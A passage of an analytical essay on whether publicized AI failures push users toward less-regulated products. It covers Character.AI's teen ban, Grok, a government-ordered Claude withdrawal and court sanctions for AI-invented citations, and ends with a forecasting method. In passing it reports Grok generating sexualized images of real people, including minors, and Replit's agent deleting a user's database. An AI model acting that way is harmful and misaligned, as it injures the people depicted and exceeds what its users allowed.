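The total is unknown mainly because teenagers could also have gone to much larger sites, such as JanitorAI, which allows sexual role-play. *JanitorAI*, a page in a directory of AI tools, estimates that the site had 135.2 million visits in October 2025, 130.2 million in November and 138.2 million in December. These figures don't show a clear surge, since visits had jumped by 34 million between February and March. But the number of visitors rose by a million in December, ten times OpenCharacter's entire user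 base, and those extra visitors could include many displaced teenagers or hardly any.

PolyBuzz, another character-chat site, grew faster. The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb estimated that it had 33.6 million visits in November, and Synaptic's *Top Tier* (2026), which uses Similarweb's estimates, reports 49 million in February 2026. The rise is consistent with users moving from more regulated products, but neither figure shows who the visitors were or where they came from.

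Displaced teenagers would be hard to detect even in industry-wide figures. JanitorAI's visitors each came about 14 times a month. If all two million teenagers had moved and visited as often, they would have made 28 million visits a month worldwide. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) covered 110 companion sites and estimated that they received between 46 and 91 million visits a month from the UK alone. The gap between those two UK figures, 45 million, is larger than the number of visits the teenagers would have made worldwide.

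Traffic to Character.AI's website shows no mass departure. The site ranked 197th in the world in November, one place from its October rank, and 201st in December, the first full month of the ban. It had 191.3 million visits in December, according to Similarweb, and 195 million in February. These figures exclude the phone app, and teenagers may have visited less than adults or kept their accounts by claiming to be older.

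A better method would follow individual users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, covering the weeks before and after 19 changes to those products. A researcher with these data could check whether accounts that discussed Character.AI before the ban later discussed its rivals. The paper instead combined the posts by community, partly to protect users' privacy, and measured distress. It cites an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Many of those users tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

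Whether the ban reduced harm depends on how many teenagers moved and how much riskier the new sites are. Suppose, for illustration, that the new sites are four times as risky and that teenagers who don't move face no risk. Total risk would fall by 60% if 10% moved, but would rise if more than 25% did. The threshold would be lower if the teenagers who moved were those already most at risk, which seems likely because the most attached users had the strongest reason to look for a replacement.

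### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The bankruptcy does not by itself show that the scandal, or the ban that followed it, drove away too many customers.

Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause of the bankruptcy but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

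The bankruptcy could have displaced far more people than the ban did, because the company planned to close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. The company will not transfer the accounts of users under 18.

### Grok's growth during a scandal

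Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of his social network, X. In late December 2025, news spread that X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors. Governments opened investigations, but Grok kept gaining users.

| Measure | Before or as the scandal began | During or after |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. market share (Reuters) | 14% in December | 17.8% in January |
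| Share of daily U.S. users of chatbot apps (Kantrowitz) | 12.0% in December | 15.2% in January |
| Downloads a day (Kantrowitz) | About 500,000 in late December | Nearly 1 million in early January |
| Rank in Apple's app store (Molla) | 44th on December 26 | 4th in January |
| Website visits (Similarweb, Synaptic) | 271.2 million in December | 314 million in February |

The first two rows come from the same research firm, Apptopia. In Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), the shares for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out smaller chatbots. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives lower figures, probably because it includes those chatbots. Grok's share was much smaller worldwide, at 3.5% of chatbot web traffic in mid-January, according to PPC Land (2026).

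Grok was already growing quickly. By Reuters' measure, its share had risen from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December, or about 1.1 percentage points a month. In January 2026 it rose 3.8 points, about 2.7 points more than that monthly average. Much larger shifts can happen without a scandal like this one. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites worldwide fell from about 76% to 53% in under a year, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to around 27%.

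None of these figures shows displacement. Grok gained users after its own failure, so people were not leaving a discredited chatbot for it. A chatbot's market share can also rise because new users arrive or people add it to the chatbots they already use.

The jump in January has several possible causes. Millions of people learned from news coverage that the app existed and what it could do. The offending feature also had its own appeal. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth, but that would explain the steady rise during 2025 better than a doubling of downloads in about two weeks.

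X's first restrictions may have led some people to download the separate Grok app. X limited image generation to paying users, but xAI left the app and website largely unchanged, and Reuters found in February that the chatbot would still produce such images. These people would have moved between products within Musk's own companies, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. April's total averages about 280,000 a day, a little over half the late-December rate if the counts cover the same countries. Fading publicity and tighter restrictions could each explain the fall. It isn't evidence that existing users left, because most people download an app only once. Average daily visits to Grok's website were also 28% higher in February than in December.

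My best guess is that publicity and the feature's appeal together caused most of the extra growth in January, while promotion on X caused most of the growth before it. We can infer little about professionals from this case, because some people wanted what Grok was doing wrong, whereas lawyers don't want a chatbot that invents cases.

### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

For professionals, the closest thing to a large move toward less-regulated products is American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the trend a security risk in a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They warned that removing the models later would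 take years.

The companies' reasons have little to do with publicized failures. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI also turned to open-weight models to save money, adapting them instead of developing its own from scratch, but it does not mention Chinese models.

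The other parts of the test are also uncertain. A company may adopt a cheap Chinese model for routine work and still pay for a better American one for difficult tasks. The open-weight model isn't always the riskier choice either. Its developer can't monitor how a company uses it or withdraw it after a fault is found, so the company has to provide its own safeguards. But a law firm that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send clients' documents to an outside supplier, as its lawyers do when they use unapproved chatbots.

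A scandal could still speed up the trend. If an American developer responded to a failure by making its model refuse more requests, some customers might switch to an open-weight model they can adjust themselves. If use of open-weight models among the restricted product's customers grew faster just after the restriction, that would be evidence of switching.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

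On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company turned off both models for everyone, Jon Keegan reported for Sherwood News. Anthropic said officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safety restrictions. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

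This case meets the first part of the test because every user lost access at once. The failure and the response are also unusually easy to separate, because few customers could have left over the fault before the withdrawal. The order came only days after Fable 5's release, and the suspected fault became widely known because of the withdrawal.

The second part depends on where customers went for those 19 days. They could have used Anthropic's older models, switched to OpenAI or Google, or installed an open-weight model. Only the last would clearly have been a move to a less-regulated product. Anthropic said the same jailbreak technique could affect OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so customers who switched to that model did not necessarily accept weaker safeguards.

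Monthly market shares can't settle this, but Anthropic's records would show which accounts went back to its older models. Records from services that sell access to several developers' models through one account could show which customers switched developers and whether they returned in July. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers would be missing from both sets of records, so researchers would have to survey them.

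I expect that few customers moved to less-regulated products because of this withdrawal. They had used Fable 5 for only a few days, so most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. A slower effect is more plausible, because a company that has seen a government order shut off a model overnight has a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup. It might not install one until months after July 1.

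### The evidence for each part of the test

| Case | Did people leave? | Did the same people arrive elsewhere? | Weaker safeguards there? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Some did; the number is unknown | Yes for some, according to developers | Yes, on the small sites | The ban, and earlier filters |
| Grok | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for sexualized images | Publicity, the feature itself and promotion on X |
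| Chinese open-weight models | Not shown | Not shown | Depends on the company's own controls | Price, customization and performance |
| Claude withdrawal | Yes, everyone, temporarily | Not established | Depends on where they went | The government's order |

Character.AI is the only case with some evidence for all four parts, and its ban on teenagers seems to have moved people to other products more than the failure did. The lawsuits over harm to children had been public for about a year before the ban, but the recruiting that the Bureau describes took off once teenagers lost access. Users who had left earlier complained about filters, not danger. The failure still mattered, because the company might not have imposed the ban without the lawsuits.

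I would therefore expect professionals to move to less-regulated products more often after an employer or a government takes away a useful tool than after bad news alone. The effect should also depend on what remains available. Lawyers whose firm bans ChatGPT, for example, have much less reason to find another chatbot if the firm gives them an approved replacement.

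## Judging the effect on checking, disclosure and safety rules

Most lawyers, doctors and programmers kept using AI after the failures described so far, though some may have switched products or stopped mentioning that they use it. Whether they now cause less harm depends partly on their safety norms, meaning their shared expectations about checking output, disclosing AI use and reporting mistakes.

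One argument is that failures strengthen norms of checking, disclosure and safety. A scandal shows professionals what can go wrong and pushes courts and employers to write rules and provide training. It also leads customers to demand safer products, as they did after the CT overdoses. The opposite argument is that failures weaken these norms because careful people give up AI and the rest hide their use. Colleagues then don't know which work to check, and people can't learn from mistakes that go unreported.

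| | If failures strengthen norms | If failures weaken norms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Courts and employers add duties and enforce them | Rules make people afraid to admit using AI |
| Training | More employers provide it | Employers ban AI or ignore it |
| Checking | Users check more than before | Users check less, as careful ones leave |
| Mistakes | People report them early | People deny or disguise them |

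Both arguments could be partly right. A strict new rule might lead one lawyer to check every citation and another to stop telling her partners that she uses a chatbot.

### How courts responded

There is strong evidence that publicized AI failures have led to new rules. Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld explain in *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026) that many courts responded to invented citations with standing orders, which apply to all the cases before a judge or court. Some orders require lawyers to certify that they have verified AI-generated content, and others require them to disclose that they used AI.

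In 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, guidance that state regulators can adopt or ignore. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what an AI tool can and can't do and check its output, including citations, before giving it to a court. According to Heidrick, the opinion also calls for managing lawyers to set clear policies and train lawyers and other staff.

After *Mata v. Avianca*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the court received 13 public comments, and that many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings.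 The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

State authorities have also taken different approaches. The Washington State Bar Association issued an advisory opinion on using AI competently and being honest with courts about it, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In January 2026, Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, the state trial court for Miami-Dade County, went further and ordered parties to put an AI certification on every pleading, motion and other court record.

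Judges have also extended responsibility beyond the person who used the AI. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations, which Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called rare. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the opposing lawyers their fees because they had not alerted the court to the citations, ABA Journal reported.

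Publicized failures clearly prompted much of this activity, but the law changed less than the number of new rules suggests, because lawyers had to file accurate citations long before ChatGPT. The larger change is that supervisors and opponents now have more reason to check citations too.

It is harder to show that the rules made lawyers more careful. Elrod wrote that invented citations had become a greater problem despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges, and cited 239 American cases involving lawyers by February 2026. That total, like the other counts of court cases, is not an error rate. Researchers could learn more by comparing false citations in Miami-Dade with those in Florida's other trial courts before and after January 2026. They would need to allow for the possibility that the certificates make judges check citations more closely.

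The conduct of Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, shows how little a written assurance can achieve. In June 2025, after a judge in an earlier case found that she had acted recklessly, she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence and honesty. About three months later, she filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations.

### What lawyers gain by admitting an error

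When the Fifth Circuit asked Hersh to explain the brief, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". She did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly, and then said it had only helped organize her arguments. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the court would likely have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

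The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) involved a longer deception. Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. His colleague William Rounds noticed this while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors by substituting two real cases with similar names, which did not support his points. In court, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible." The judges fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before the court for six months.

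The court said it punished them so severely because they had repeatedly been dishonest. It wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they asked to correct the brief.

The difference between "likely" in *Fletcher* and "may" in *Lnu* matters because the two courts were describing different kinds of honesty. Hersh could have earned leniency by answering truthfully after the judges had caught her. Sethi and Rounds found their error before the judges asked about it. Their court made the vaguer promise, even though a safety norm should encourage people to report errors found that way.

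Suppose a lawyer finds a false citation in a brief she has already filed. If she reports it, the court will fine her $1,000. If she says nothing and the court finds out, it will fine her $5,000. Considering only the money, reporting the error costs her less on average if the chance of discovery is above 20%, and staying silent costs less if the chance is lower.

Discovery was far from certain in *Lnu*, since the government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their brief. Courts can therefore encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for people who come forward or by making undisclosed mistakes more likely to be caught. *Noland* raises the risk of being caught by giving opponents a reason to check for invented cases, but it gives the lawyer who made the mistake no reward for disclosing it.

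A clear promise of leniency would encourage disclosure more than a vague one. The Fifth Circuit has said that a warning may be enough for an unintentional first offense if the lawyer has already recognized the mistake and apologized. A lawyer who has found an error in her own brief may not know about that precedent or may doubt that another court would follow it.

Actual penalties don't yet show that courts consistently reward honesty. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 after she admitted using AI to draft a brief with nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Her fine was $1,500 less than Hersh's, but the court also sent its order to the authorities who could discipline her, and many lawyers would rather pay the extra $1,500 than face a disciplinary inquiry. The Fifth Circuit's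 order against Hersh included no such referral.

Enforcement also varies for reasons other than whether the lawyer was honest. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes one court that only warned a lawyer over AI errors, and a Seventh Circuit judge who dissented over "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations." This variation makes it hard for lawyers to judge what consequences they'll face for admitting an error.

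Lawyers may learn the consequences of lying from news coverage, just as they learned from *Mata* that chatbots invent cases. The ABA Journal stated that lesson from *Lnu* in a headline, "Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions." In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer who had cited invented cases pointed to his "extreme remorse" and asked for a $1,000 sanction. Lawyers pleaded remorse long before AI, so this doesn't show that *Fletcher* changed anyone's behavior.

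Outside the courts, some evidence suggests that workers are becoming more open about using AI. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) describes a survey of 2,037 employed Americans for WalkMe, which sells software to businesses. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. If scandals were making people more secretive, one would expect more of them to do this. But more secretive people may also be less willing to admit it in a survey.

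### Policies and training inside firms

Law firms have been slower than courts to write rules. In autumn 2025, the year after the Bar Association published Opinion 512, only 9% of the firms in 8am's survey had a written AI policy that they actively enforced. More than half had given no training on responsible use and had no formal strategy for providing it.

The 9% counts only enforced policies. In Clio's 2026 survey, more than 40% of solo lawyers and small firms had an AI policy of some kind. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, but many of those policies probably aren't enforced. The 9% may understate how many lawyers work carefully, because a lawyer who practices alone has little need for a written policy and no one else to enforce it on.

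Neither survey shows whether scandals led firms to adopt policies, since showing this would require the same figures from before 2023. Lawyers seem to be learning about AI without formal training. According to Heidrick, the share who named lack of AI knowledge as a significant barrier to adoption fell from 38% to about 20% in a year, but 19% of firms felt very prepared for the changes that generative AI will bring over the next five years.

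Training is patchy outside law too. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 58% of AI users in a poll of 6,500 people across seven countries had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks.

### How much people check

Surveys give very different impressions of how much workers check AI output. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* warns that many workers accept AI output with little review, while Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes engineers as checking almost everything. Desmarais (2025) reports that most employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted using AI results at work without fact-checking them.

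| Source | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 Americans who gave a usable answer, May 2025 | 75% check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always" |
| Resume Now | More than 1,000 employed Americans | 35% review output rarely or only occasionally |
| Allwork.Space | More than 400 engineering professionals and students | Nearly 90% verify output before relying on it |
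| Desmarais | Employees in 47 countries, late 2024 to January 2025 | 56% had made mistakes at work through unchecked AI use |

These results conflict less than they seem. Someone who checks every third answer would count among the 75% in the first row and perhaps the 35% in the second, and she could also have made a mistake with an answer she didn't check. Engineers may check more because they are used to verifying calculations, but the engineering survey included students and came from a company that makes online calculators.

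By October 2026 the headlines had become more alarming. Cawley (2026), in *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, wrote that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. That claim and the 75% could both be right, because a survey that counted only people who verify every answer would produce a much lower figure than one that also counted people who check sometimes.

For court filings, checking only some of the citations may not be enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of the citations an AI tool produces are fake and a lawyer files briefs with 20 citations each. If she checks none, about 33% of her briefs will contain at least one fake citation. If she checks a random three-quarters of the citations in each brief, about 10% still will. She could truthfully tell a pollster that she usually checks and still have to answer to a judge for those briefs.

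People also check selectively. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who gave a usable answer said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This works for absurd answers, but an invented court case usually has a plausible name and a correctly formatted citation. About a quarter said they compared the output with other sources, which is more likely to catch such errors.

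Even a lawyer who looks up every case can miss that a real case does not support the argument. The Ninth Circuit warned that these errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because finding them requires reading the source closely. It cited 2024 tests in which legal research tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions, though it noted that newer versions may do better.

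Elrod observed that AI errors in court are now often false quotations from real cases. This could be because lawyers learned from *Mata* to confirm that a case exists but not to read it. It could also be because AI models have improved and invent fewer cases, so the shift is only weak evidence that lawyers check more.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the engineering professor Karen Feigh, who points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something but not when they have checked it enough. They can't tell whether there is an error or where it might be. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they didn't check because it would defeat the purpose of using AI.

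More warnings may not help. People who were shown sample notices by Kelley and colleagues disliked statements that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy," and some wanted to know how to do that quickly. The survey measured which wording people liked, and nobody has shown that the preferred notices make people check more.

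None of these surveys compares what the same people said about checking before and after a scandal. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares data from 17 countries over time and finds that since 2022, worry about AI has risen and trust has fallen while adoption has grown. But worried users may still not check, particularly when they are short of time.

### How organizations respond in public

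Organizations can learn from one another's failures only if someone explains what went wrong. In aviation, specialist investigators publish detailed reports that the whole industry can use. The AI Incident Database is meant to serve a similar purpose for AI, but it relies mainly on news stories.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. The database's editors had labeled 163 reports about 48 of the incidents as responses. Only five of those reports were official statements that the developer or the organization using the system had volunteered. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims or lawmakers, or comments to journalists in which companies often blamed a customer or supplier.

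Other organizations could learn little even from the five official statements. One was a Microsoft blog post about learning from the 2016 episode in which its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. Richards and colleagues found that the companies said they intended to improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents where both the developer and the deployer were unknown, most of them deepfakes, made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organized, police investigated and state lawmakers promised new legislation. The demands for rules came from the people harmed and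 their representatives.

Large technology companies responded more seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm or when the victim was another organization, which suggests that outside pressure led to fuller answers. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organization, whereas users who saw Tay's messages got the blog post. These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, so they are better used to guide further research than to estimate the effect of outside pressure.

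The study can't show how much companies learned in private. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, and the editors may miss announcements that do appear. Replit published its changes within days of deleting Jason Lemkin's database. When a company keeps its fix private instead, its own users become safer, but nobody else learns how to prevent the same failure.

### Rules that keep AI use visible

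A rule can discourage careless work without giving people a reason to hide their use of AI. In *Lnu*, for example, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules when he signs and files a false statement, whether AI or a person produced it, and it did not punish the lawyers for using AI. Under that rule, a careful lawyer loses nothing by disclosing that she used a chatbot. The rule also covers human mistakes and won't go out of date when software makers add AI to another product.

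Certification rules also help by reminding lawyers to check their work when they file. But a question about AI use can encourage a false "no," and a lawyer may not know the answer if a colleague wrote the draft. As part of the discipline, the Ninth Circuit required every lawyer at Sethi's firm to disclose AI use in all filings for two years. If other lawyers see disclosure as a punishment, they may be less willing to disclose AI use voluntarily. Requiring lawyers to certify that every citation is accurate, without asking about AI, would keep the reminder and avoid that problem.

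Inside a firm, managers need to know which work involved AI so that they can check it. Robinson and colleagues recommend that firms require staff to tell a supervising lawyer when they have used AI. Staff are more likely to comply if the firm provides an approved tool, because they can then disclose its use without admitting that they broke a rule. An approved tool can also keep records that help the firm trace an error and find other documents with the same fault.

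A firm could also promise not to discipline employees who promptly report their own unintentional errors, while treating concealment as serious misconduct. The promise should not cover repeated carelessness, or employees would lose a reason to check their work. Early reports would let the firm tell the court before anyone else notices the error, when leniency is most valuable.

Sethi's firm, by contrast, said that it banned AI and required its brief writers, who were law graduates without licenses, to check their citations. Its lawyers admitted that they did not normally check those citations, and later conceded that the writers had probably used AI anyway. A writer who had used AI and found an invented case would have had to admit breaking the ban to report it.

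Sethi and Rounds also claimed that they had not suspected AI because the firm prohibited it. The court did not believe them, but another manager could honestly assume that staff were following a ban and check their work less. *Lnu* can't show how often bans fail, because a ban that works never leads to a court order.

### When a ban makes sense

The case for a ban is stronger where nobody can catch an error before it does harm. A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, but the eating-disorder charity's chatbot gave advice directly to vulnerable people without anyone reading it first. Medical transcription software that deletes the recording poses a similar problem, because nobody can check the transcript against it.

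Confidential information raises the same problem. In the poll that ASIS International reported, 43% of workers said they had shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools. A lawyer who pastes a client's medical records into a public chatbot can't undo the disclosure by checking the answer. A firm therefore has good reason to prohibit this even if it encourages AI for other work.

A ban can also do harm, because people may make more mistakes without the tool than with it. Judging a ban requires comparing the harm from errors that would slip through with AI to the harm from errors and delays without it. Banning AI for one task usually gives up less of its benefit than banning it entirely.

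Whether people obey a ban depends on who controls access. A hospital can refuse to buy software that deletes recordings, and a programmer can withhold the password to a live database from an AI agent. Unlike these bans, a rule against using chatbots on personal phones relies on people's honesty, so a manager who imposes one still has to check the work as if someone had broken it.

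## Forecasting adoption after the next publicized failure

A manager choosing between banning AI and requiring staff to check its output needs some idea of what staff will do after the next scandal. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made one of the first forecasts of this kind in May 2023, while the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* was still deciding whether to punish the lawyers. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, he wrote that he suspected the story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against making the same mistake. He reasoned that people ignore warnings on a screen but respond well to stories.

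Two years later he wrote that he had "naively assumed" this. By then Charlotin's database listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 that December, and Vaquill reported 2,184 by October 2026.

### What the forecast got wrong

Willison was forecasting errors rather than adoption, and he was wrong if he meant that publicity would keep invented citations rare. He did not account for self-represented litigants or for lawyers new to AI. Most lawyers who use AI today had not started by mid-2023, and they had little reason to remember a story about a tool they had never used. In 2025 Willison pointed to another factor he had left out, the time legal research takes, which keeps lawyers returning to AI despite the cautionary stories.

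His retraction may go too far, because recorded cases can multiply even as each user becomes more careful. After accounting for growth in the number of users, entries for American lawyers still rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. If the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented citation halved over that period, the product of AI-assisted filings per lawyer and the chance of an error being caught and recorded must have grown about 13-fold. That could happen if, for example, filings per lawyer quadrupled and the chance of being caught rose a little more than threefold. Those are large increases for one year, but courts had just started looking for these errors, and nobody has measured either number.

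*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that as AI makes drafting cheaper, lawyers and litigants will probably file more, so courts could have more citations to check even if a smaller share were false. It also found that the rate at which GPT models invent legal citations has not fallen consistently from one model to the next. A forecaster therefore can't assume that newer models invent them less often.

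Scientific papers are easier to study because researchers can count all the citations, including the correct ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracked the share of citations that match no known publication. Typing and matching errors left some citations unmatched even before language models, so it used that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. The excess grew especially after mid-2024 and reached roughly 147,000 citations in 2025, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The excess would also grow if more scientists used AI, so it does not measure the error rate per user.

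Willison's forecast had no number, date or source, so people can still argue about whether it was wrong. A testable version would be that, among briefs American lawyers drafted with AI, a smaller share would contain an invented citation in 2025 than in 2023, but no court keeps the records needed to settle it.

### Why a scandal should not be assumed to stop a trend

Forecasts about AI in general have more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by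 July.

Those 18 months included the Replit deletion, the Deloitte refund and hundreds of court decisions about invented cases. Todd's review shows that AI companies' revenue beat expectations in spite of these failures. It can't show that the failures had no effect, because none of the forecasts was about the effect of a scandal.

Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close. On a test of very hard mathematics, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high.

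His account of his own errors is more useful. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Someone forecasting adoption just after a scandal will be tempted to make a similar mistake by lowering their forecast before any figures show adoption slowing.

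### The procedure

1. Name the group and the measure. In August 2025, lawyers at small UK firms were more than twice as likely as those at large firms to rely heavily on AI, according to Legal Futures' *AI use gaining ground rapidly across legal profession*. In mid-2026 they were less likely to use it weekly. A forecast about "adoption" at small firms could be right on one measure and wrong on the other.
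2. Extend the trend from before the failure. Near the top of the scale, an S-curve, which projects the ratio of users to non-users, works better than a straight line.
3. Adjust for the kind of failure. The adjustment should be larger if the news teaches users about a risk they did not know, or if one organization can cut off access for many people. It should be smaller if users can prevent the harm by checking.
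4. Split the forecast by group, since a fall in one group can cancel a rise in another.
5. Correct for hidden use. A survey settles only what people report, so the forecast should state reported use and give a separate estimate of actual use.
6. Write a question that a named source will settle on a named date, and decide in advance what happens if the source doesn't publish the figure.

### A worked example: UK lawyers in 2027

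LexisNexis's figure for total use, 94%, is too close to 100% to be worth forecasting. Weekly use, at 74%, and daily use, at 34%, have room to rise or fall.

The next survey may not report either of them. LexisNexis' *Integrating AI into legal workflows*, which covers the survey of December 2025 and January 2026, gave figures for particular tasks but none for overall or weekly use. The summer surveys are a better choice. LexisNexis published one on September 1, 2025, and the next exactly a year later. The question could therefore be:

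*What percentage of all respondents will LexisNexis report as using AI for legal work at least once a week, in a UK survey conducted between April and August 2027?*

The question resolves on October 31, 2027. If LexisNexis has published no such figure by then, the forecast is void, and a figure from another survey does not count.

#### Extending the trend

There is no earlier figure for weekly use, so its trend has to be estimated from a similar measure, the share of lawyers using AI for legal research. That share rose from 65% in the winter survey to 69% in mid-2026, so the ratio of users to non-users grew about 20% in half a year, or 44% a year. If the same ratio for weekly use grew at that rate, weekly use would reach 80% by mid-2027. Law360's measure of frequent use among American lawyers grew much faster, and at its rate weekly use would reach 87%.

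The author assumes the ratio will grow by 60% a year, closer to the British figure because the group is British. That gives 82%.

#### Adjusting for the failure

The "no new scandal" forecast assumes that new cases of false AI-generated citations keep coming at about their recent rate. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) tallies confirmed and suspected British cases, and added seven in a single update. In September 2026 a tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had defended himself with misleading AI-generated citations (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). In November judges found that the Crown Prosecution Service had again cited a case that does not exist (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

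Even a prominent citation scandal would probably have little effect on adoption. In June 2025, lawyers who had relied on fake cases narrowly avoided contempt proceedings in the High Court, according to the SRA's *In the news*. Reported AI use among all UK lawyers rose from 46% in January 2025 to 61% that August. Barristers had the most reason to worry because they argue in court, but their use rose from 29% to 43%, according to LexisNexis' *The Bar faces an AI culture clash*. The ratio of users to non-users grew by about 85% in both groups.

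This comparison is rough. The figure for all lawyers includes barristers, solicitors read about the ruling too, and adoption in both groups might have grown faster without it. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the ruling held back the lawyers it concerned most. Large firms did not stand out as reluctant either. In a mid-2026 survey, 78% of their lawyers used AI weekly. The survey took place around the time that Pinsent Masons, an international firm, referred itself to its regulator over AI errors in a court case, as LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reported in May. For another scandal of this kind, the author would lower the forecast by one point at most.

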